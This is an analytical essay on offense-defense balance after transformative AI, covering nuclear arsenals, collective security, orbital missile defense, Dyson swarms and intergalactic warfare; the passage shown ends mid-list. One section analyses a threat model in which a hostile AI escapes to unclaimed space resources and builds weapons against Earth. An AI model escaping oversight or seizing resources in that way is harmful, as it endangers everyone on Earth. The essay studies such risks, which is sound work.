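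By January 2026, the total had fallen to about 12,187 warheads, a drop of more than 80%. Submarines had made it possible to retaliate after a nuclear attack long before the total began to fall, so that ability alone cannot explain the decline. Arms treaties and the end of the Cold War made both sides willing to give up weapons that had added little to their safety for decades. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745.

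New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, it had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and Russia offered to keep to the treaty's central limits as long as the United States did. A month after the treaty expired, France announced that it would enlarge its stockpile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

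Kristensen and Korda suggest that the most important reason for modernizing arsenals may be to keep a secure second strike as rivals' weapons and defenses improve, but they also list aging equipment, media hype and corporate lobbying. A government's purchases are therefore an unreliable guide to what its safety requires.

### China's small arsenal and its recent growth

China kept a small arsenal for decades while the superpowers built tens of thousands of weapons. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that "just four hydrogen bombs" could completely destroy a country like West Germany. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), Chinese leaders in the 1980s judged their force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities. They then stopped producing weapons and the material for them. The arsenal still had almost no ability to reach the United States, but the United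 States was then close to being an ally.

China's small nuclear arsenal is the best real example of a government deciding that it had enough, even though its main rival had vastly more. But China was also poor, and for decades its leaders believed that the country had more important priorities and saw no immediate external threat (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Stopping might have been harder if another thousand warheads had cost almost nothing.

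China's arsenal has grown quickly since then, from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 now, and the US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Since 2020, China has also built some 320 silos for long-range missiles. Zhang argues that China still applies the same standard, but to a different adversary. After 2011, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main rival, and they worried that American precision weapons and missile defenses, which lowered s and raised I in the formula above, could leave them unable to retaliate.

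The silos fit this explanation, since even an empty silo can absorb an attack. An attacker that could not tell which silos were loaded, and used two warheads on each, would need 640 to destroy them all, about 41% of the number of warheads New START had allowed the United States to deploy.

Some American officials think China wants equality with the United States, or the ability to coerce its neighbors. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asked whether China still has its traditionally limited aims. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, emphasizes the two sides' widening misperceptions of each other more than any deliberate plan. If Zhang is right, the growth of China's arsenal should slow once China is confident it can retaliate, provided American defenses stop improving. If the growth continued well past that point, the other explanations would be more plausible.

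In November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits on their arsenals. President Trump said that day that "you only need about ten" nuclear weapons but that deep cuts would be hard for him, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has less reason than Russia or the United States to accept a cap, since those two countries each have more than 5,000 warheads, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks but* (2026). China would benefit from equal cuts but not from a freeze at current levels.

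### Collective security in five wars

Collective security can protect a country only if the attacker is weaker than the countries that actually help. Suppose the strongest member has a fraction L of all military resources, and the others contribute a fraction f of theirs. They can stop it only if

f(1 − L) ≥ θL.

The United States accounts for a third of world military spending. If spending measured strength and θ were 1, everyone else could stop it with about half of their resources. With the same θ, stopping a member that had half of all resources would take everything the others had. If it had 90%, they would fail even if they all contributed everything, unless θ were about 0.11 or less.

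The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, required its members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in violation of its rules. Its council could only recommend military action. The United Nations gave its Security Council the power to order both, but any of five permanent members can veto a decision. Five wars show how these arrangements worked:

| Victim and attacker | Response | Result |
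|---|---|---|
| Manchuria, a region of China; Japan, 1931 | The League sent a commission and condemned the occupation, but imposed no sanctions. | Japan left the League and kept Manchuria until 1945. |
| Ethiopia; Italy, 1935 | About 50 countries imposed sanctions, which left out oil. Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. | Italy conquered Ethiopia within eight months. |
| South Korea; North Korea, 1950 | The Security Council called on members to help. Sixteen countries sent combat troops, with the United States providing most of the outside forces. | South Korea survived, and the war ended close to where it had begun. |
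| Kuwait; Iraq, 1990 | The Security Council imposed sanctions, then authorized force. | A coalition led by the United States expelled Iraq within seven months of the invasion. |
| Ukraine; Russia, 2022 | Russia vetoed action by the Security Council. Many countries sent weapons and money but no armies. | Ukraine has survived as a state but has lost territory. |

The attackers that the UN helped defeat were much weaker than the United States, which wanted to fight them. The Security Council could act on Korea only because the Soviet Union was boycotting it, and on Kuwait because the Cold War was ending. Japan, Italy and Russia each had a permanent seat on the council that was supposed to stop them. The record is therefore better evidence that small states can get protection against middle-sized attackers than against very powerful ones.

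Britain and France also hoped that Italy would help them contain Germany, so they were reluctant to impose sanctions that might do it serious harm. The sanctions they chose were too weak to save Ethiopia, but they still angered Italy, which moved closer to Germany. Britain and France may have ended up worse off than if they had acted firmly or not acted at all.

Russia's nuclear weapons helped keep other countries' armies out of the war in Ukraine. Besides protecting a state from attack, a second-strike capability can protect an attacker from the coalition that is supposed to stop it. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders' joint declaration in Shenzhen did not mention the war, and Vladimir Putin said the declaration would not compel countries to comply.

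### Whether states can rely on others

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that collective security requires governments to trust one another when misplaced trust could destroy them. They must give up using force to change borders, treat an attack on a distant country as an attack on themselves, and believe that others will do the same. Mearsheimer gave many reasons to expect this to fail. For example, it can be hard to tell who started a war, and members may be friends of the attacker or hope that somebody else will do the fighting. An automatic promise to respond could also turn a local war into a general one.

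Charles and Clifford Kupchan replied in *The Promise of Collective Security* (1995) that Mearsheimer was attacking the most demanding version of collective security. It can also take the form of a concert, in which the major powers consult and coordinate without any automatic duty to fight. The great powers of Europe did this after 1815 and avoided war with one another for almost 40 years. In an earlier article, the Kupchans set out three conditions for collective security to work. No state can be too strong for the others to defeat together, the major powers must broadly agree on what an acceptable international order looks like, and they must have at least a minimal sense of political community.

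The two sides disagreed most about what happens when a promise fails. The Kupchans thought the most threatened states would still join forces, as they would have done without an organization. Mearsheimer worried about countries that had counted on the promise. The Kupchans' answer works for a country that has kept strong forces and good alliances, but that country has saved little by joining. One that disarmed because it trusted the others has saved much more, but it has much less to fall back on.

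The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) avoids some of these problems by promising less. Its members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, though each decides what help to give. The alliance mainly protects members against outsiders, so they do not have to agree on how to punish one of their own. Members also plan together and station troops in one another's countries in peacetime, which makes it harder for an ally to stay out of a war. No outsider has conquered a member since NATO was founded in 1949, not even Iceland, a founding member with no army. This record only suggests that NATO protects its members, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it.

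When members of an alliance trust their strongest ally less, they need more forces of their own, even if no rival has added any. NATO countries spent $1,581 billion on their militaries in 2025, and the United States accounted for 60% of that. SIPRI attributes the recent surge in European spending mainly to the war in Ukraine and uncertainty about American guarantees. Germany's military spending rose from 1.1% of output in 2016 to 2.3% in 2025. NATO has set a target of 5% by 2035, including 1.5% for related needs such as protecting infrastructure.

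### How often states have disappeared

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts a state as dead when it loses control of its foreign policy to another state, whether by conquest or by peaceful union. By that definition, 66 of the roughly 200 states that had existed since 1816 had died, most of them violently. Violent state death has almost stopped since 1945. The exceptions include South Vietnam, which disappeared in 1975, and Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in 1990 but could not keep. UN membership has grown from 51 countries to 193, including many that could not defend themselves against a large neighbor.

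Some small states survive with almost no weapons. Costa Rica, for example, abolished its army in 1948. So a party can be much weaker than its neighbors and still be safe for generations. Under the θ model, such a party would not be safe if every strong neighbor were a destructive attacker.

Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported after 1945. Nuclear weapons, trade and the difficulty of ruling hostile populations may also have helped, but their effects are hard to separate because they arrived in the same period. Before 1945, buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die because each rival feared that the other would take them first. A small owner whose stars lay between those of two much larger owners could face the same danger.

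States can also suffer serious losses without ceasing to exist. The norm against conquest did not stop strong countries from replacing weaker ones' governments. Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to conquer entire countries had become rare since 1945, but that governments still seized small pieces of territory. If a norm allowed similar seizures after transformative AI, a person who owned a few star systems could still fear losing them one at a time to a neighbor.

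### The dispute over measuring the balance

Much reasoning about when an arms race will stop depends on the offense-defense balance, which some scholars doubt anyone can measure. Jack Levy pointed out in 1984 that writers had used the term for several things, including how easy it is to take territory, how much an attacker must spend, and how much a state gains by striking first. Evidence about one of these doesn't necessarily support a theory about another. Keir Lieber later looked at railroads, artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons, and argued that such technologies had shaped the outcomes of wars much less consistently than offense-defense theory requires. Tanks, for example, help an army attack but also help a defender rush reserves to a breach.

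Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann answered this kind of criticism in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998). They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces, a ratio roughly equal to 1/θ. They compared particular pairs of countries and counted geography, the size of forces and the nationalism of the people who would be conquered, as well as technology. They also assumed that both sides use their forces as well as possible, so a badly planned war does not count as evidence about the balance. Military planners already make similar estimates when they assess how a possible war would go.

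Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, perhaps because tanks and aircraft had given attackers a large advantage, or perhaps because the French had put their best forces in the wrong place. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition excludes such mistakes, but applying it still requires judging how well France could have done with a perfect plan. Governments went to war in both 1914 and 1940 with badly mistaken answers to such questions.

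Ukraine spent 44% as much as Russia on its military in 2025 and kept most of its territory, which might suggest a θ of about 0.4. This estimate is very rough, because SIPRI counts donated weapons as the donor's spending, not Ukraine's, and a dollar does not buy the same amount in both countries. The true figure could be well above or below 0.4, and it could change with the next generation of drones.

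Glaser and Kaufmann are right that measurement is possible in principle, and their definition is clear enough to use. But as the critics say, actual estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a θ of 0.3 from one of 0.6, which was the difference between facing one navy and facing two under the Washington treaty. Planners could not make even imprecise estimates for weapons that nobody has built, although physical limits on speed and energy might still rule out some values.

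### What may not carry over from states

Death has limited rulers' conquests in ways that would not apply to a ruler that could live for millions of years. A 60-year-old dictator cannot expect to enjoy the distant benefits of ruling the world, but an AI system with stable goals might value those benefits as much as immediate ones. Death also ends some dangerous regimes. However, a ruler who never had to hand over power could make longer-lasting promises and would lose more future cooperation by breaking them.

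Conquest has also become hard to profit from. People resist, skilled workers flee, and an occupier may have to spend heavily to keep order. But an uninhabited star has no population to resist, and AI workers could run captured equipment without the losers' help. In the earlier model of a predatory attacker, an owner facing a θ of 1 had to spend half of its holdings on defense. If the attacker could use only a tenth of what it captured, 9% would be enough. Small states today may be safe partly because attackers could use only some of what they captured, and this protection could shrink or disappear.

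Slow growth has given governments time to respond to one another. If a country's military resources grow 3% a year faster than its neighbor's, it gains only 16% on that neighbor in five years, about the time it takes to plan and build a major warship. If it doubled its resources every year while its neighbor's stayed the same, it would be 32 times as strong after five years. China took about seven years to double its nuclear arsenal, which gave American officials time to count the silos, argue about what they were for and begin planning a response. A defender that noticed two years late that a rival was doubling its strength every year would need four times the defenses it had planned.

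## Conflict in Earth orbit and the Solar System

Any expansion beyond Earth would begin in orbit. One company now operates more than 10,000 satellites there, and several countries have weapons that can destroy them.

### Satellites as targets

A satellite in low orbit circles Earth about once every 90 minutes, on a path that anyone with a good radar can predict. An attacker can destroy it with just a small missile that climbs into its path, because the satellite's speed supplies most of the collision's energy. An aluminum ball one centimeter wide that hits at 10 kilometers per second has about as much energy as a one-ton car traveling at 43 kilometers per hour.

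The United States, Russia, China and India have all tested anti-satellite weapons in space. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett 2026) counts 6,904 pieces of debris from the tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit. Orbital debris from all sources includes more than 1.2 million pieces larger than a centimeter, according to FAS's *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*.

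In actual conflicts, countries have so far interfered with satellites only by non-destructive methods such as jamming and hacking. Samson and Brett report 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the first three years of the war in Ukraine. Fear of debris may explain part of this restraint, since debris threatens everyone's satellites, including the attacker's. An attacker with few satellites has less to lose from debris. American officials say that Russia is working on a nuclear weapon for low orbit that could disable satellites in its line of sight and slowly damage others with radiation.

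### Why few interceptors are ever in position

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a missile defense system, which his administration calls Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. The interceptors would ram missiles during the boost phase, while the rocket engines are still burning and before the missile has released its warheads and decoys. This phase lasts only three to five minutes, so an interceptor must already be nearby. But an interceptor in low orbit soon moves out of range of any launch site it passes over, so at any moment most of the fleet is too far away to stop a launch from that site.

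Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how large the fleet must be. In a simplified version of their calculation, an interceptor travels at speed v, the missile burns for time t, and the defense takes time w to detect the launch and fire. The interceptor can then reach any missile within a distance r = v(t − w). If Earth's radius is R and the defense must cover launch sites up to latitude L, then the number of interceptors needed in orbit for each missile launched at once from the same place is about

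4 sin(L) × (R/r)².

The table uses an interceptor speed of 4 kilometers per second, a delay of 30 seconds and the latitude of North Korea's northern border:

| Time available before the missile is out of reach | Interceptor's range | Interceptors in orbit per missile |
|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds (what supporters of a similar system assumed in 1990) | 2,280 km | 21 |
| 245 seconds (an older Russian liquid-fuel missile) | 860 km | 150 |
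| 190 seconds (an estimate for China's silo-based missiles) | 640 km | 270 |
| 100 seconds (a fast-burning missile) | 280 km | 1,400 |
| 60 seconds (a very fast-burning missile) | 120 km | 7,700 |

The attacker chooses the burn time and can shorten it without adding much weight or losing much payload. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate that a missile with a 100-second burn need be only 5% heavier than a slower one. The defender needs five times as many interceptors against it as against a missile that burns for 190 seconds. Cutting the burn to 60 seconds would reportedly sacrifice less than 20% of the payload, and the defender would then need 28 times as many interceptors as against the 190-second missile.

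Giving people time to decide whether to fire also requires heavier satellites. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, calculates that in one design, a satellite that fires as soon as it has a target must weigh 855 kilograms. Allowing 30 more seconds for the decision raises the weight to 2,490 kilograms, because the satellite needs a bigger rocket to make up the lost time. This gives governments a reason to let computers fire without human approval. Wright thinks firing immediately would be a mistake, because the defender would know too little about where the missile was going.

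A partial fleet gives almost no protection. Wright finds that 2,000 interceptors of 240 kilograms each would cover only 23% of the sky at middle latitudes, even if they fired without delay. An enemy could track them and launch through a gap. Defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model are also poorly protected at low levels of force, but they become safe once they cover every point. In orbit, full coverage stops only one missile at a time from each place, so stopping a second missile launched alongside the first requires a second complete layer.

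### The price of Golden Dome

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a system of this kind would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. CBO's version, described in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, has 7,800 interceptors and could engage ten missiles at once with two shots at each, which means 390 interceptors in orbit for each one in position. Air resistance limits each interceptor's life to about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. Cheaper rockets would not reduce the total much, because CBO already assumes low launch prices, and launches make up less than 5% of the cost.

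The interceptors would cost $743 billion over the 20 years, or $74 billion for each missile in the wave. Even if each enemy missile cost $500 million over the same period, θ would be about 150. The estimate is higher for faster missiles. According to UCS's *Golden Dome*, the American Physical Society calculated that stopping ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles would take about 40,000 interceptors, and that building and launching the first set could cost about $1 trillion.

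These ratios depend heavily on the price of an interceptor, which CBO assumes is $22 million. At $1.3 million, the most optimistic price Stein and colleagues consider, the 270 interceptors needed against a 190-second missile would cost about $350 million before launch and replacement, and θ might be close to 1. But the enemy could respond by building faster missiles or shooting at the interceptors. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors. The weapons Russia and China have tested since then are probably much more expensive than those in the study.

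General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says outside groups reach such large totals by multiplying the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The administration estimates the cost at about $185 billion but has not published the design. Guetlein has also said the interceptors will not go into production unless they are affordable (Defense One, 2026). Without them, CBO's total would fall to $448 billion. In November 2026, a Republican-led Senate committee cut the program's $17 billion request in a draft bill, according to *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026).

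So a θ far above 1 has not led the United States to spend without limit. It has mostly relied on the threat of retaliation, and its leaders are still arguing over whether to buy even a partial defense. Trying to build a defense can still make rivals arm, because Russia and China have to plan for what the system might become. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) notes that a defense against nuclear missiles protects people decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately.

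Missile defense is an unusually hard case, though, because one nuclear warhead can destroy a city and the interceptors cannot stay above the launch sites. Farther from Earth, guards could travel alongside whatever they were protecting. An owner of a million separate solar collectors could also lose a thousand of them with little harm. In such a case, θ might be far lower than for cities under missile attack.

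### How a swarm could outclass Earth

A Dyson swarm is a very large set of collectors around a star that captures much of its output. Even an unfinished swarm that captured one-millionth of the Sun's output would collect about 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts, some 2,200 times the roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reaches Earth.

At Earth's distance from the Sun, these collectors would have about 550 times Earth's surface area. If they weighed a kilogram per square meter, an asteroid about 60 kilometers wide would contain enough material to build them. After transformative AI, machines might do the mining and building with little human labor.

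People on Earth could keep all their land, oceans and sunlight and still be unable to resist an attack. Even if they used every watt of sunlight that reaches the planet, they would be safe from a destructive attacker with the whole swarm only if θ were below about 1 in 2,200. In practice they could use much less, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. With 1% of Earth's sunlight, θ would have to be below about 1 in 200,000.

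A swarm's owner would have little reason to attack Earth for its energy, because seizing all of Earth's sunlight would increase the owner's supply by less than 0.05%. Modest defenses might therefore be enough to deter it. The danger would come from an owner that wanted to harm the people on Earth or feared that they would later build a swarm of their own. If such an owner could beam a thousandth of its power at Earth, the total energy reaching the planet would more than triple.

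A nearly complete swarm of solar collectors could harm Earth without any weapon, by blocking sunlight. A swarm that captured a millionth of the Sun's light would dim everything farther out by only a millionth on average, but one that captured half would dim it by half, though its owner could leave a gap for Earth. Because inner collectors shade outer ones, rival owners might race to build closer to the Sun. Overheating would limit how close they could get, since a flat black panel at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun would reach about 770°C.

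### Three stages of competition

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, describes three stages at which one party could take control of the long-term future. In the first, it gains control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody succeeds, the contest moves to the Solar System, where a party could dominate by building a Dyson swarm. The third stage is a race for the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage determines about 70% of the outcome, the second about 30%, and the third almost none.

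The second stage could begin with an ordinary asteroid-mining company that builds solar panels to power its mines, then uses the extra power to mine material for more panels. In a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, machines mine 99% of the material for a swarm in the last four years of a 31-year project. Stone calculates that a rival starting four years behind would need about 80 times the leader's original investment, or $40 billion if the leader had started with $500 million.

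How much a lead matters depends on how fast the machines can copy themselves. Suppose that they start with a total mass of a million tons and grow until they have built the millionth-part swarm:

| Time to double | Time to build the swarm | Size advantage from starting a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.3 years | 4,096 to 1 |
| One year | 28 years | 2 to 1 |
| Five years | 140 years | 1.15 to 1 |

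Nobody knows which row is realistic. Stone expects a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion. A critic replied that machines doubling every month could take Mercury apart in about four years, if they could get rid of the heat. Stone agreed that construction could go faster than the 2013 model assumes, but said a shortage of some rare material might limit the pace. Another critic objected that most of the technology needed does not exist yet.

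The doubling rate also affects whether anyone would notice in time. If the machines doubled once a year, half of the swarm would exist a year before it was finished, and rivals would have decades to respond. If they doubled every month, only 0.02% would exist a year before the end. Stone puts the chance that a builder would disguise the early work as mining at only about 20%, and doubts that the disguise would work for long. One critic pointed out that developing such an industry would take a research program larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

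Another objection is that the contest would probably be over before it reached space. Machines that can copy themselves on an asteroid can presumably copy themselves on Earth too. Anyone who had them would already be growing as fast as possible, and would be unlikely to let a rival get a year's head start. Earth may also have enough room for growth that the leader could win without leaving it. Stone answers that a weaker party could still overtake the leader by investing more in space, but grants that a much more intelligent AI on Earth might defeat a swarm.

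Large structures in space may also be easy to break. A wide, thin mirror that focused a giant laser could collapse after a single impact. This fragility would help Earth's defenders against some weapons, but destroying one of a swarm's many separate collectors would leave the others working.

### Would a defensive AI have to expand?

People might keep their protective AI systems on Earth, under the control of companies, police forces and armies whose mandates might not cover space. Some writers on AI warn that an AI with hostile goals could then escape to where nobody else was using the resources and build a giant laser or redirect an asteroid. They conclude that defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon someone could build from what the defenders leave unused.

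In the θ model, suppose the defenders control D and nobody has yet claimed U. They are safe only if

D ≥ θU.

This condition is the same as the earlier one for a destructive attacker, except that unclaimed resources replace the attacker's. If θ is 1, the defenders must take half of everything even though they have no enemy. Defenders who had only Earth's sunlight would need a θ below about 1 in 2 billion to be safe from someone who might use the rest of the Sun's output. If θ were higher, even people who wanted nothing from space would have to expand for safety, just as Hobbes thought moderate people would be driven to conquer.

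But defenders would not have to match a swarm if they could stop it while it was still a small factory, when a few missiles might be enough. To do this, they would need to watch the whole Solar System and be able to reach any part of it quickly, which should take far fewer resources than claiming half of it.

Distance makes this harder. A projectile traveling at 30 kilometers per second takes about 58 days to travel the distance from Earth to the Sun, and 4.7 years from the Sun to Neptune. A factory that doubled in size every month would be almost four times as large after 58 days. In the 4.7-year case, it could finish the millionth-part swarm more than two years before the projectile arrived. Defenders based on Earth would have to rely on lasers or station weapons throughout the Solar System in advance. Like the orbiting interceptors, most of those weapons would be far from any given launch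 or factory.

The remedy might also create a security dilemma. An actor that could destroy any factory in the Solar System could decide who may build one, so other owners would have reason to build weapons against that actor.

The argument is strongest if growth is fast, one hostile AI can escape undetected, and no other owner in space would oppose it. If several owners were already there, each would have a reason to stop a newcomer from taking everything, and Earth's defenders would need fewer resources of their own.

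### Deudney's case against expansion

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that colonizing space would make humanity less likely to survive, and that people should give up the project. He would keep communication and weather satellites, and use space to protect the environment and reduce the danger of nuclear war.

The engineer Kenneth Roy, who reviewed the book, sets out several of its arguments:

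- Anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it.
- Weapons in orbit could strike anywhere within minutes, so a country that controlled orbit could dictate to all the others.
- Space settlements would depend on fragile life support, and their rulers might control people very tightly to prevent sabotage.
- Settlements would grow apart, perhaps into different species, and could go to war with each other or with Earth.

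The asteroid argument depends on how likely misuse is. An asteroid a kilometer wide hits Earth roughly once every 500,000 years. Even a deflection system that always worked would make people less safe if the chance of someone successfully using it to aim such an asteroid at Earth exceeded 1 in 500,000 per year. At 20 kilometers per second, the impact would release energy equal to about 68,000 megatons of TNT. The swarm that captures a millionth of the Sun's output would collect more energy than that every second, so its owner would have little need for asteroids as weapons.

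Roy replies that many of these dangers do not come from space. Countries can deliver nuclear weapons by aircraft or torpedo, and they will develop AI and genetic engineering on Earth whether or not anyone settles Mars. He fears a tyrannical world government more, and thinks colonies might restrain it from outside. Colonies could also help Earth recover from a natural disaster. But he accepts that advocates of space settlement have not explained how they would stop one deranged person who controlled an asteroid.

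Other reviewers disagree about how well the book supports its conclusion. Perkovich (2022) calls it "magisterial" and shares its concern about conflict in orbit, warning that cascading debris would leave "no salvation in and through space". *Dark Skies* (2023), a review with the same title as the book, finds most of it careful and scholarly but says Deudney gives little support for his prediction that his policies would lead to better results.

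That criticism seems right about giving up colonization after transformative AI. The fewer people expand, the more a single violator can take, so a ban would most endanger the people who obeyed it. Deudney's remedy could improve security only if its supporters could detect and stop violators, which would require some of the same patrols and weapons that make expansion frightening. Before anyone has self-replicating machines, a ban would be much easier to check, because a violator would have to launch huge amounts of material from Earth.

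### Whether the early phase is the hardest

Security is probably harder in this phase than after people have spread to many stars. Everyone would live within a few light-hours of everyone else, and most people would live on one planet. The largest resources would be unclaimed, a small lead could grow quickly, and nobody would have had time to build defenses. Stone also expects early combat between spacecraft to favor the attacker.

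The threat of retaliation might still keep the peace. If collectors are easy to destroy, the owner of a swarm has a lot to lose, and people on Earth could hide weapons among the asteroids to threaten the swarm. As with nuclear deterrence, this would fail if the owner didn't care about its losses or could destroy the hidden weapons first. It would also fail if the owner could attack anonymously.

The amount needed in this phase could still be tiny by cosmic standards. If θ were 0.1, a group would need about 9% of the Sun's output to defend itself against a destructive attacker that had the rest. That is less than a tenth of one star for the whole group, while an equal share of the reachable universe would be 240 billion stars per person. But the group would need this energy early. The nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so a guaranteed share of distant galaxies would not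 protect anyone while a rival was building a swarm around the Sun.

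## Conflict between stars and between galaxies

In a contest for the Sun's resources, every target would be within light-hours of every weapon, whereas light takes millions of years to travel between galaxies. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) analyzes a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light-years away. Millidge is an AI researcher, not a physicist, and warns that some details may be wrong.

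In this scenario, two civilizations with roughly equal resources each control an entire galaxy and use the energy of all its stars. Both have already invented everything useful that known physics allows, and nothing travels faster than light. Millidge concludes that attacking would take far more mass and energy than defending, so a prepared defender could hold out for millions or even billions of years. An unprepared defender could lose most of what it had in the first strike.

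### Lasers and old information

Collectors around a star could turn much of its light into a laser beam, and the near-empty space between galaxies would absorb almost none of it. Millidge imagines an attacker concentrating 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns, on a region a few hundred kilometers across. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which a beam of that power would deliver in about a millisecond. (Millidge mistakenly gives 10 microseconds, and Rob Wiblin's 2026 retelling for 80,000 Hours repeats the error as "a few microseconds".) The defender would get no warning, because the beam travels at the speed of light and no sign of its firing could arrive before it.

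An anonymous physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that beams spread out as they travel. Millidge suggests lasers thousands of kilometers wide, but hitting a spot with a radius of 300 kilometers in another galaxy would take an array about 100 million kilometers wide, two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. The critique gives a figure at least a thousand times larger, which looks like an overestimate. A fixed target would be vulnerable whichever figure is right. Lasers only 1,000 kilometers wide would spread their light over a region much larger than Earth, but at 10³⁵ watts they would still destroy the planet within hours.

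Aiming is a much bigger problem for the attacker. Observers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to get here, so they would have to aim using information that will be 5 million years old when the beam arrives. They could predict the positions of stars, planets and the galaxy's central black hole well enough to hit them, but not the position of a habitat whose owner had moved it at random.

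Suppose a habitat changes its velocity by 100 meters per second, less than half the speed of an airliner, just after the light the attacker will use to aim leaves it. If we ignore gravity, the habitat could be anywhere within about 1.7 light-years of its expected position when the beam arrives. If the attacker spread all 10³⁵ watts over that area, each square meter would receive about 130 watts, less than a tenth of the intensity of sunlight at Earth. A change of only 1 meter per second would not protect the habitat, because the attacker could cover the smaller area with a beam more than 900 times as bright as sunlight at Earth.

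Lasers would therefore devastate solar collectors around stars but be nearly useless against billions of habitats that keep moving. Earth is one of the easiest possible targets. Millidge recommends moving part of civilization away from planets as a precaution against older civilizations, although none has attacked in the hundreds of millions of years that life on Earth has been visible from other galaxies.

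### Projectiles that can steer

An attacker needs a weapon that can locate its target in flight to hit something that moves. Millidge considers projectiles traveling at 90% or 99% of the speed of light, which need no explosives because their motion supplies enough energy. An attacker could aim them at a broad region of the galaxy and program them to select targets during the last 10,000 to 100,000 years of flight. Small thrusters would then be enough to steer each one toward a particular habitat.

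These projectiles are slower than light, so the defender could see them coming. If the defender saw a launch from Andromeda at 90% of light speed, it would have about 280,000 years before impact. The warning falls to about 25,000 years at 99% and 2,500 years at 99.9%. But launching each kilogram at 99.9% takes more than 16 times as much energy as at 90%.

The attacker would try to hide both the launch and the flight. A galaxy full of industry might mask the launch, and a projectile could stay cold, turn off its radar and release its heat away from the defender. But little else in intergalactic space is larger than a dust grain and moves at nearly the speed of light. Millidge expects defenders to place sensors far outside their galaxy and to scatter dust along the likely approaches. At 90% of light speed, a dust grain weighing a millionth of a gram hits with the energy of about 28 kilograms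 of TNT, so even a thin cloud could damage a projectile or make it glow.

### How little it takes to make a projectile miss

A defender only has to push a projectile slightly sideways, rather than stop it or absorb its energy, because space is so empty that the projectile will probably never hit anything else.

A 1,000-kilogram projectile at 90% of light speed carries about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules. A defender might push it when it is one light-year away to make it miss by 10,000 kilometers.

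1. The projectile will arrive in 1.1 years, or about 35 million seconds. To miss by 10,000 kilometers, it needs a sideways speed of about 0.29 meters per second.
2. At this speed, relativity makes the projectile 2.3 times as hard to push sideways. It needs about 650 kilogram-meters per second of sideways momentum.
3. Light carries momentum equal to its energy divided by the speed of light. The projectile must therefore absorb about 2 × 10¹¹ joules of light coming from the side.

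That is less than two billionths of the projectile's energy. If nothing else mattered, the defense cost ratio θ for this exchange would be close to 10⁻⁹, compared with about 150 for the missile defenses discussed above.

In practice, most of the laser's light would miss. The table assumes an infrared laser 1,000 kilometers wide and a projectile that presents one square meter to the beam:

| Distance when the defender pushes | Light absorbed ÷ projectile's energy | Share of the beam that hits | Laser's output ÷ projectile's energy |
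|---|---|---|---|
| One light-year | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 part in 110 million | 0.2 |
| One light-day | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 part in 850 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One light-hour | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | About half | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One light-minute | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | Nearly all | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One light-second | 0.05 | Nearly all | 0.05 |

With this laser, the best distance is about one light-hour. Farther out, the beam spreads too much, and closer in, the projectile has too little time to drift off course. A laser ten times as wide would work best at ten light-hours, where the ratio would be a tenth as large.

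The critique of Millidge's essay similarly objects that deflecting a projectile from one light-hour away would take a great deal of energy. It estimates that making a billion-kilogram projectile miss by 100 kilometers would take about 10²⁰ joules. But such a projectile would carry about 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

Several things could raise the ratio further:

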